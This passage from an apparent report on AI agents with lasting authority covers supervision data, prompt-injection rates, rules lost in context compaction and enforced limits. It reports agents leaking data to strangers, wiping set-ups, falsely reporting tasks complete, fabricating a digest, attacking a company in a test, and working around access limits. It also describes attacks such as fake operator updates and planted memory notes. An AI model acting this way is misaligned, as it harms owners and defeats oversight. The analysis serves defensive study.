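| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Monitoring email and alerting people to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |

Owners seem to give agents the most freedom where a single mistake would do little harm. But each score covers a single call, because Anthropic cannot reliably link API requests to one another. A series of harmless-looking calls, such as Luna's replies to an employee who kept arriving late, would score as low risk throughout. Anthropic also cannot tell real actions from tests, so some of the trades may never have happened.

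The study does not cover agents that run on other companies' models, so it would not have included Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5. It would also miss an agent running on an open model on its owner's computer, where no provider sees the calls.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, which lets users approve each action or have all actions approved automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the periods from when Claude starts work until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

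Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

A user can interrupt an agent only while paying attention. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns had grown from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes in the few months before January, and then shortened somewhat. Someone at a keyboard can supervise by interrupting, but this is much harder for the owner of an agent that works every night for six months.

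Anthropic reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Requests for approval made up 11 per cent of the stops. These stops are some evidence that Claude Code can recognise when to hand control to a person, an ability that Shapira and colleagues found missing in their agents. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

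### Approval without reading

A person who clicks "approve" counts as involved, even if they have not read the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

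Approving 97 per cent of requests could be correct if nearly all of them are safe. To find out whether people notice dangerous ones, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

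Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous, stopped 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real owner, so the numbers may exaggerate how careless owners are. The decline over a session is still hard to dismiss. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run longer. The comparison also leaves out how often auto mode blocks a safe command, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

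Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task.

Users did push back on larger decisions, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval. Many of those rejections were probably about taste or technical approach rather than danger, but they show that users were reading the plans. An owner may therefore get more protection from five approvals a week on important decisions than from two hundred a day.

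Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps the following week. The February figures on automatic approval in Claude Code date from when users had to approve each action by default, so they probably understate how many sessions now run without such approval. The change does not affect the figures from the public API, where other companies decide how people supervise their agents. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

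### The work of watching

Early users describe supervising agents as a job in itself. For *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) interviewed several people who build or advise on agents. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, said that most agents in companies "absolutely require a babysitter". Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, compared OpenClaw to a toddler that someone has to oversee. He would let an agent scan his LinkedIn messages overnight but was not sure he would let it answer customer feedback.

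Greenstein had also had a good experience. His agent arranged by email for a dry cleaner to collect his clothes, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup, and told him when it was done. The agent worked across several systems without help, but the task was bounded and its completion could be verified on camera.

Goldman quotes Breeanna Whitehead, who builds AI systems for executives, as saying that people tend either to trust agents too much and clean up afterwards, or to check every output and wonder why they have more work than before. She recommends deciding beforehand which tasks to delegate fully, which to review quickly, and which to leave to people. One of her clients wanted to automate emails to investors. The agent wrote them well but couldn't tell when an investor was losing interest, so a person still had to decide whether to send each one.

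These interviews give the opinions of a few people whose businesses depend on AI. They date from February, and agents have improved since, but better agents may not reduce the total work of supervision if owners respond by running more of them. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a page of customer stories, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He goes back to approving actions by hand when the work affects other teams.

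### More companies use agents, but earnings have not followed

Large companies are giving agents more work. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey carried out in May and June of 1,719 people in 97 countries. Among respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their company was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22 per cent.

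Over the same year, the share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's operating earnings stayed at about 37 per cent. That figure covers every kind of AI at companies of all sizes, while the 40 per cent covers only agents at large companies. It also counts only whether AI had any effect on earnings, so it would not change if a company that already earned money from AI earned more. The two figures therefore don't show that agents are failing to pay for themselves.

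Supervision might be offsetting some of the gains, since 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. The survey didn't test this, and Tinkoff and colleagues put more weight on companies' failure to redesign how they work. About a fifth of respondents said running costs were limiting their use of AI.

The survey provides little evidence about delegated authority because it defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps by themselves, which covers both an agent that drafts replies for a person to send and one that sends them. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 6 per cent of respondents whose organisations gained most from AI were more likely than others to say they had decided when a person must check AI output, and more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised actions. This may mean that supervision helps companies profit from AI,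 or only that companies that use AI more have more to supervise.

### Eight weeks of failures that nobody noticed

Surveys and usage data can count a failure only if somebody notices it. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied failures that had gone unnoticed, in a personal assistant that he runs on OpenClaw. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest from his notes, and sends the results to his phone. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, he documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator reported that all was well:

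| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or its software | 1 | A command missing from macOS made a working tool appear unavailable |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | The model left out one line, and every later item appeared under the wrong label |
| Errors lost or stripped of detail | 5 | An exhausted quota reached Wu as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | 4 | A digest reported a crisis that had not happened |
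| Missed steps and faulty diagnosis | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

Wu calls the fabrications "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into a believable but false message. In the clearest case, a damaged character caused a request to fail, and a programming mistake then put the error messages into the file where the next step expected notes. The model was supposed to find themes in those notes, so it wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system delivered as a normal digest. The real attack on Hugging Face came later, in July. If the job had crashed instead, Wu would have had a missing digest to investigate.

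A one-symbol change to a script fixed the problem by sending error messages somewhere the model would not read them. Like the agents that accepted truncated data in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, this agent had no sign that its input was faulty.

Wu attributes all four fabrications to language models, but by his own description, ordinary code produced one of them. After the model's call failed, the code filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it. A model therefore invented the content in three of the 22 incidents.

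In another incident, the agent finished a task and saved a note in HEARTBEAT.md, apparently using the file for temporary notes. The note caused OpenClaw to run its heartbeat instructions, so the model answered every message with the code word that the software discards, and Wu got no replies for 13 hours.

The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and rules. Even so, a person reading the output discovered about 70 per cent of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. This is partly because Wu included only failures that the automatic checks had missed, which left few other ways to find them. He was also an unusually attentive owner who set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would.

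Wu's review of the first 15 incidents is more informative. No check in place at the time would have fully prevented any of them, but checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from recurring. He also found 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and reporting success. He now tests each new check by deliberately causing the fault it is meant to catch.

The proportions come from one system with one owner, so they may not apply elsewhere. Claude helped run the system, write up the incidents and draft the paper. Wu has published the records, but nobody independent classified the causes. The data also exclude failures that were still unnoticed in June, some of which may have lasted longer than 60 days.

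### Ordinary software faults

Most of Wu's incidents began with the kind of mistake that programmers made long before language models. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in 21 popular projects for building systems of several cooperating agents. They collected 22,848 closed issues (problems or requests that users and developers had posted and the projects had marked as finished) and selected 944 that concerned the interaction of agents.

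The most common problems were in coordinating the agents and running their tasks. In one example, a managing agent passed a structured record to software that expected plain text. The main causes were faulty workflows, poor connections to tools, and memory problems. Developers most often responded by changing the workflow. A more capable model would not necessarily have prevented these faults, because many were in the software around the model.

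Selecting the relevant issues was difficult. In a trial on 500 random issues, two researchers judged 102 relevant. A language model's decisions matched theirs 90.4 per cent of the time, but the published totals imply that it missed 20 of the 102 and wrongly included 28 others. The final 944 are only about 4 per cent of all the issues, compared with 20 per cent in the trial, so the full selection was either much stricter or missed many relevant cases. The ranking of common problems is therefore more useful than the counts.

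Rehman and colleagues collected their data in November 2025, before OpenClaw became popular, and the data doesn't cover private company systems. People also tend to post an issue when something visibly breaks. A mismatched data format stops the program, so the developer looks for help, but if an agent invents a crisis at Hugging Face, its owner may just read the digest and believe it.

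## Why written instructions do not reliably limit an agent

Ordinary programming fixed many of the faults in Wu's assistant because they were in the code around the model. Failures to follow an owner's rules are harder to fix because owners usually write the rules in plain language, and such rules work only if the model reads them, gives them priority over other text and applies them correctly. Shapira and colleagues offer several explanations for why models often fail to do this, and later experiments have tested some of them. The loss of rules through compaction has the best experimental support. The explanations about what agents understand of other people and of themselves rest mostly on cases from the February trial.

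### Instructions and outside text arrive in the same form

A model processes its context window as one sequence of tokens, which includes the owner's rules, customers' emails and any web pages the agent has opened. Labels show what kind of source each part came from, but they are part of the same input and affect the model's behavior only as far as it has been trained to follow them. The model therefore has to infer which text has authority, so one line in an email can redirect an agent that has been following its owner's rules.

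Older software had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a database command into a website form, and the site runs it. Programmers now prevent this by setting the structure of the command before inserting the user's text, so the database can't treat that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this remedy doesn't carry over to language models because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates commands from data, and because developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

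A mailbox agent can't ignore every instruction from outside. "Please send the invoice to our new address" could be an ordinary request from a customer or an attempt at fraud. The agent has to know who sent it and whether the owner would want it done.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that developers can never prevent every prompt injection in shared-embedding models. It argues that the model cannot reliably recover where text came from, that untrusted text enters the computation that controls the model's behaviour, and that finite training cannot cover the unlimited ways of expressing the same instruction. Even if the proof is correct, it rules out only perfect prevention. It would still hold if attacks succeeded once in a million attempts, a rate most owners could accept.

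### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers try to reduce the problem by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions so that the higher-ranked source prevails when two conflict. OpenAI ranks system messages from the model's provider highest, followed by instructions from the application's developer, the user, and tool outputs.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the rule for handling conflicting instructions. The rule starts with B, the set of all possible responses, and goes through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest. If C is the set of responses that the next source's instructions allow, B shrinks to B ∩ C. If no response is in both sets, B stays as it was and the model ignores the lower-ranking instruction. A user who asks for a secret PIN should therefore get a refusal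 if the system message forbids revealing it.

Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher- and lower-ranking instructions. A second model wrote the lower-ranking message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it to be more effective. A short program then checked whether the response still obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. Across 16 tests, the average share of responses that obeyed it rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Against people who adapted their attacks, the share rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, so about one attack in eight still worked.

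The trained model did slightly worse in comparisons of ordinary chat responses. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages did not improve, staying at 86 per cent.

Other evidence is less encouraging, though some of it is older. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the instruction hierarchy brittle and describes models that give too much weight to a user's lower-ranking request, but the evaluations it cites date from 2024 and 2025. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that an earlier test, IHEval, supplied scripted tool calls instead of letting the model choose its own actions. A model could do well on such a test and still act on a bad instruction when it makes its own tool calls.

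The hierarchy ranks kinds of source rather than individual people, which is the larger limitation for agents with many contacts. In a shared Discord channel, messages from the owner and from a stranger would normally both count as user messages, so a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would have no reason to prefer the owner. Storing instructions in files can also change their rank. If the agent opens a memory file with a tool, the owner's rule arrives as tool output, which has the lowest rank. If the agent copies a stranger's request into its own operating instructions, the request appears among the owner's rules in the next session.

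### How often prompt injection now succeeds

Developers now publish much more detailed figures than they did when the February trial began. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Doug and Mira. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for newer models, published with Claude Opus 5 in July. These come from a general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

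| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 1 | 0.2% |
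| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan test | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan test | 15 | 20.0% |

Attack success rates depend so much on the setting and the number of attempts that a single rate for a model means little. About 31 per cent of attacks on a browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded before Anthropic's safeguards were applied, according to another VentureBeat report. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. This is the strongest evidence against treating prompt injection as a permanent weakness. But The Decoder describes it as a result for Anthropic's own software, so it may not apply to Opus 5 in a permissive OpenClaw set-up.

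OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks in chat, but on an average of 3.77 per cent when the attack came through tools or outside content. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to find such weaknesses. OpenAI had also used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, so the low figure partly measures resistance to an attacker that GPT-5.6 was trained against. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, October 2026) attributes to OpenAI a score that would put the newer model's indirect failure rate at about 2.9 per cent. The report is second-hand and from a minor outlet, and it is unclear whether the two tests are comparable.

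Training a model on more attacks doesn't always improve its defences. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers trained copies of a small model on attacks from two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but the copy trained on the first tool's attacks was less well defended. New attacks succeeded against it on up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The researchers think that the tools mostly reworded a few tricks.

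Their own method rewards the discovery of new techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether it serves what the user asked for. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time, although attackers who revised their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the difficult tasks. The check is useful because the agent can apply it without deciding which text is an instruction and which is data. It works best for bounded tasks such as summarising a web page, where sending a password to a stranger plainly doesn't help. It is harder to apply when an owner says "run my mailbox", because sending almost any email might serve that request.

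These results weaken Shapira and colleagues' claim that prompt injection is "a structural feature" and not a fixable bug, at least if the claim means that attacks must remain common. But the results don't show that a model can verify who wrote a message. The tests also mostly measure attacks planted in material that an agent reads while working for a user, whereas in February the researchers got much of what they wanted by asking for it in chat.

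### How a stored rule disappears or changes

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that after compaction, agents work from the summary instead of the full history because the software would otherwise have to compact the history again for every request. If the summary leaves out a rule, that rule has no further effect unless someone repeats it or the agent finds it in a file.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* suggests that a model summarising a session keeps what is needed to continue the task, and that the rules are not needed for this. In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2 per cent of the descriptions of features, 35.9 per cent of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8 per cent of the limits on what to do or touch. An agent can often recover a missing feature from existing code, but the code won't show that the owner wanted to approve every deletion. Asking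 for rules in the summary isn't enough, because the prompt in the study's benchmark runs explicitly requested constraints that should persist.

*Governance Decay* found that violations depended more on the summary than on the agent reading it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 per cent of trials with its own summaries and in 53 per cent with DeepSeek's. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software left intact. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message and by 45 points when the rule came from a memory entry.

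Violations rose by 50 points for a company's own rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's Social Security number. An owner could therefore watch an agent refuse obviously dangerous requests for weeks without realising it had lost the spending limit.

Better summaries might remove much of this problem. In the benchmark runs, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of three rules per compaction, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. *Lost in Context Compaction* reports that storing rules separately and adding them back after each summary preserved over 90 per cent of them, whereas ordinary summaries preserved an average of 17 per cent. That 17 per cent is lower than the 81 per cent from real coding sessions, probably because the researchers placed most of their rules once, at the start of about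 100,000 tokens of other material, and mainly tested smaller models.

Storing rules separately protects them from being lost in summarising, but not from someone who claims the authority to change them. *Governance Decay* tested this with a fake operator update stating that it replaced the stored rules. Agents broke the stored rules in 17 per cent of trials, and in 10 per cent when the rules were labelled as impossible to override in conversation. An agent's rules can also change without any compaction if the agent edits its own instruction files or follows a linked document, as Ash did.

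### "Do nothing until I approve"

Suppose an owner asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete and adds, "do nothing until I approve". The rule can stop having effect at several points:

1. **When the agent reads the message.** It has to interpret "nothing". It might wait before deleting emails but archive them or unsubscribe from newsletters, which the owner may also have meant to forbid.
2. **During a long session.** The text is still in the context window, but prohibitions can lose force as a conversation grows, as the experiments on omission constraints found.
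3. **At the first compaction.** The summary may leave the rule out and change the task. In one session from *Lost in Context Compaction*, a request for suggestions became a task to delete promotional and spam emails.
4. **At the next message.** The user in that session told the agent to continue, and it deleted ten emails. With the original rule in view, "continue" would have meant more suggestions.
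5. **At later compactions.** Each summary builds on the last, so a missing rule rarely returns. In the benchmark runs, summaries lacked 0.92 of the three rules on average after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.
6. **In a new session.** The rule survives only if someone saved it where the agent will read it. OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before compaction, but the model decides what is important. A saved rule may also fall outside the part of a long file that the software loads.
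7. **When somebody approves.** The agent has to judge whether that person is the owner and what the approval covers. Permission to delete ten newsletters could become a note that "the owner approves deletions", with no limit or expiry date.

The rule can also last too long. If the owner approves the whole list but the agent's notes still include the instruction to wait, the agent may do nothing for weeks, like the OptionWorld agents that waited for permission they already had. Ding and colleagues propose conditions for stored information that would address some of these problems. For example, permission should not extend beyond its original scope, and deleting information should remove every copy.

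Mail software that blocked every change until the owner approved it from a verified account would enforce the rule at all seven points.

### Whom the agent serves

Shapira and colleagues argue that agents lack a stakeholder model, meaning a coherent picture of whom they serve, whom they are dealing with, who else their actions might affect, and what they owe each of these people. Without that picture, an agent tends to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or forcefully. This would explain why the agent Ash gave a stranger a list of other people's emails after the stranger complained about a delay. OpenClaw's instructions name the owner, but the language model has no independent way to check that a message comes from that person.

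But the agents had some idea of who their owners were. Ash at first noticed that someone had copied Wendler's name. Its later mistake may show only that it had no reliable record of his account ID. The same paper attributes the weakness to something more fundamental than "an engineering gap", but the impersonation case alone doesn't establish that.

The argument is stronger when the people affected never speak to the agent. An agent can use a verified ID to confirm that a message comes from its owner, but not to decide whether the owner's colleague may see a letter about the owner's health, or whether it may publish an attack on a volunteer such as Scott Shambaugh to get code accepted. A list of permissions could cover the colleague, but it would be much harder to list everyone a public post might harm.

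### More autonomy than competence

According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw agents act at level L4 on Mirsky's autonomy scale but have the understanding of level L2. An agent at L2 doesn't reliably recognise when to hand over to a person, yet OpenClaw agents can install software, run any command and change their own configuration. This mismatch would explain why the agent Ash started background programs with no stopping point and reported that the set-up was complete.

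The L4 label describes the permissions people gave the agents, which an owner can reduce. Shapira and colleagues accept that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, so the mismatch between the two is not inevitable. The agent's judgement about when to ask for help may be harder to change.

That judgement was unreliable. The agents in the trial often asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act autonomously, yet Ash wiped its email set-up without asking its owner. A general instruction to be more cautious might have produced more questions about routine work without stopping Ash from wiping the set-up.

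Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, and OpenAI now rewards models for reporting that a task is broken. Such training may help, but Anthropic's research model, which stopped its attack on a real company, continued in more than half of the reruns. One such stop is therefore weak evidence that an agent will reliably stay within its limits.

Greater capability can make the problem worse. A more persistent OpenAI model got past a restriction that had stopped earlier models. Shapira and colleagues had warned that the gap might widen if engineering made agents more capable without improving their judgement.

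### Who can read the channel

An agent with several channels also has to keep track of who can read each one. Shapira and colleagues say that agents lack a private deliberation surface, where they can work something out before anyone else sees it. Many models do produce hidden reasoning, and OpenClaw lets owners keep it out of the chat, but the agent can still reveal private information by writing it to a file, including it in a summary of a tool's output, or posting it in the wrong place.

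Ash announced in a public channel that it would reply by email only. It had evidently understood that email was more private, but it didn't consider the privacy of the message it was writing. Hiding its reasoning would not have prevented the leak, which was in the final message.

Software could label each channel with a list of its readers, or hold back a message until the agent had checked that list. Nobody tried either measure in the trial, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the agent not knowing who could read each channel. Even with a label, the agent would still have to work out what readers could infer from a message. For example, "I will reply privately" reveals that there is a secret, even without giving any details.

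### Helpfulness towards whoever is asking

Shapira and colleagues suggest that Ash made its concessions to the angry researcher because it was trained to be helpful. Such training may also lead other agents to favour the person in the conversation over an absent owner, which would fit the discounts that Claudius kept giving.

Training doesn't always have that effect. Agents in the February trial refused to forge emails or alter records, and Opus 4.6 cheated its simulated customers when its prompt put profit first. So helpfulness explains some failures better than others.

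Guo and colleagues showed that helpfulness and obedience to rules don't have to conflict much. When the system message contained a safety policy, their training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent, and the model remained helpful on the same tests. However, its score for matching users' preferences in ordinary chat fell from 0.46 to 0.40. If customers prefer a more accommodating model, a developer has some commercial reason to limit this training.

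### Fundamental and contingent failures

Shapira and colleagues call failures contingent if better engineering would probably remove them, and fundamental if they may require a different architecture. They acknowledge that some problems have both aspects. For example, the lack of a private workspace is an engineering problem, but the agent may also fail to understand that other people can read the workspace it has.

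They treat the confusion of instructions and data as fundamental, citing the constitution that a non-owner could edit and the false owner who contacted Ash in a new channel. The false owner is a poor example, because an ID check outside the model would have stopped the impersonation. Such a check would not stop every injection, though, since a verified owner can still forward a hostile email.

The constitution is a better example of a mixed failure. A fixed copy would have blocked the later edits, but Ash had already agreed to let a non-owner help write its rules. Preventing that would have required better judgement from Ash or software that let only the owner change the rules.

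The loss of rules through compaction looks largely fixable, since storing them separately preserves most of them and needs no change to the model. It is harder to tell whether agents' failure to recognise the limits of their competence is fixable too. Shapira and colleagues doubt that better software around the model is enough to solve it, and the repeated runs at Anthropic support that doubt. But training is another option, and nobody has shown that current architectures cannot learn to recognise these limits.

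Calling prompt injection a "fundamental" problem implies both that developers cannot guarantee complete prevention with current architectures and that they cannot make successful attacks rare. The theoretical argument supports the first claim, but the second looks doubtful after the results for Opus 5. A single attempt succeeded against that model 0.2 per cent of the time, so 1,000 hostile emails as effective as those in the test would produce two successful attacks on average. Few mailboxes receive that many expertly written attacks, but an agent that can make payments might attract them.

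## Whether agents suited to short tasks can hold standing authority

An owner might accept two successful attacks in 1,000 hostile emails if the agent only sorts newsletters, but not if it pays invoices. Whether to give an agent standing authority therefore depends on how much harm its failures could do as well as how often they happen. The case against doing so is that an agent working from written instructions can do a bounded task well, but its owner cannot rely on it to keep its own actions within rules for months.

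The words "its own" limit the claim to an agent restrained only by its instructions. The claim could be true even if the same agent worked safely for years inside software that blocked its worst mistakes.

### The argument against

The argument has three premises:

1. A bounded task ends, and someone can check the result.
2. A standing role has no such end. Over months, it gathers new people, exceptions to the rules, and errors in the agent's stored notes.
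3. If the chance of a serious breach stays constant, however small it is, a breach becomes nearly certain over a long enough period.

Ding and colleagues point out that stored notes can shape or authorise an agent's later actions. An attacker can plant a false note in an ordinary exchange, and the note may have no effect until long after the conversation has ended.

Agents can also save their own mistaken inferences and treat them as settled from then on, as Anthropic (2026) describes in a March submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Software that scans incoming text won't catch the resulting action, because by then the agent is working from notes it already trusts.

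Shapira and colleagues come close to the full claim when they judge that their agents could not reliably tell when to defer to their owner. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal published by the internet company Cloudflare, Silverlock advises designers not to trust any run of an agent. He wants software to authorise every action separately, because "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." But he doesn't conclude that agents should never have lasting jobs.

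The premise that a serious breach is nearly certain eventually is true, but it proves less than it seems to, because it applies equally to a human bookkeeper and doesn't specify how soon a breach is likely. At a 1 per cent chance per week, an owner has about a 41 per cent chance of at least one serious breach in a year. At one in 10,000 per week, the yearly chance is about 0.5 per cent, which many owners would accept. None of the trials described earlier measured this rate for a standing role.

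The rate may not stay constant either. It falls when an owner fixes a faulty rule and rises if errors accumulate in the agent's notes. Anthropic said in March that most criminals could still earn more from phishing or ransomware, but it expected attacks on agents to become more common because agents would gain access to more valuable data and accounts.

### Better models

Models are improving quickly, so next year's agents may break rules less often than evidence from early 2026 suggests. Cotra, of METR, has publicly admitted to underestimating AI capabilities more than once. Some of the progress is in safety. In a simulated attack, newer Anthropic models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5.

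The argument that a serious breach is nearly certain over time would also fail if agents steadily improved. Suppose the chance of a breach starts at 1 per cent a week and halves every six months as the owner installs better models. The expected number of breaches over all future time is then about 0.38, and the chance of ever having one is about 32 per cent.

Nobody has shown that breaches decline this steadily. A new model can also fail in ways the old one did not, as OpenAI found with its more persistent model. An owner who upgrades twice a year never has a long record of the current model's behavior.

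### Fallible people

Companies already give employees standing authority without proof that they will never break a rule, and some employees do forget policies, take bribes or click on fraudulent links. Companies manage this risk by requiring two signatures on large payments, comparing the books with the bank statement, and dismissing people who steal. Procedures can help agents too, as Anthropic found when it made Claudius check prices before quoting them.

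OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security staff, gives an example of how an agent can differ from both an employee and conventional software. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within its payment rules, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. OpenAI expects that an employee would recognise the new commitment and ask someone, and that conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover the case, but the agent may do neither.

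The employee in OpenAI's comparison is a little idealised, since people also renew subscriptions without thinking. Agents differ from employees more clearly in speed. Silverlock points out that an agent with access to a database and the internet can copy a table and send it away before controls designed for people react. Agents are also harder to replace with something better suited, because a second agent running on the same model is likely to share the first one's weaknesses, while a new employee will have different ones.

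The comparison with people therefore supports giving agents lasting jobs only if the procedures work at the speed of software and don't depend on the agent recognizing when a task is beyond its abilities.

### Limits outside the model

Enforced limits meet both conditions. They also weaken the argument from near certainty, because an agent can't delete a database that its credentials don't let it reach, however many years it runs. The main measures deal with different failures:

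| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | The agent reads or changes things unrelated to its job | Someone has to work out what each job needs | The agent misuses access that the job does need |
| Approval before irreversible acts | The agent sends, pays or deletes because of a mistake | Delay and a person's time | The person approves without reading |
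| Spending caps | Large or repeated losses | Legitimate large payments have to wait | A small payment creates a large commitment |
| Independent checks of results | False completion reports and invented figures | More software, and some false alarms | The check relies on the same faulty data |
| Logs and rollback | Hidden actions and damaged data | Storage, and records of private matters | Nobody can recall an email or a disclosure |
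| A stop that works remotely | The agent carries on after its owner objects | Useful work stops halfway | The harm is complete before anyone notices |

Narrow credentials would have protected PocketOS, whose agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file. *Back to the Future*, NIST's August post about agents and identity, warns that a fixed API key works for anyone who obtains it and usually gives broad access. It recommends tokens that expire quickly and work only for a particular service and purpose. It also recommends giving agents their own identities, because if an agent logs in with its owner's password, the records don't show which of them acted.

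It is hard to decide how little access is enough. Silverlock observes that administrators may grant too much to avoid support requests. He suggests using activity records to find permissions that a job never uses, but acknowledges that an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency. Repeated refusals of access may mean either that the agent needs more access or that an attacker keeps trying.

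Even well-chosen permissions leave workarounds that the owner didn't foresee. Anthropic describes an agent without email access that sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another agent, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budgets and offer letters that it is allowed to read. Each agent uses access that its owner granted, and the owner could welcome the same workaround if the request were slightly different.

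Approval would stop some of these actions, but Anthropic argues that if people have to approve everything, they "might as well do the task directly." Approval also becomes less effective with repetition. Silverlock compares it to User Account Control, the Windows feature that asked for confirmation so often that people stopped reading the prompts. Most of Anthropic's paid testers likewise let a dangerous command through. Approval is therefore best kept for a small number of irreversible actions, and each request should include the recipient, the amount and the expected effect.

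A spending cap would not have stopped the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example, because the price was within the limit. Caps need to limit the total as well as each payment, because an agent that can give refunds of up to $50 could give away $5,000 in a hundred refunds.

To verify results, OpenAI advises companies to put checks as close as possible to the system where the action takes effect. For example, they should confirm a refund in the payment system, because the agent's own report may be false. A second model can flag doubtful cases, but OpenAI warns against relying on it alone to prevent something that must never happen automatically.

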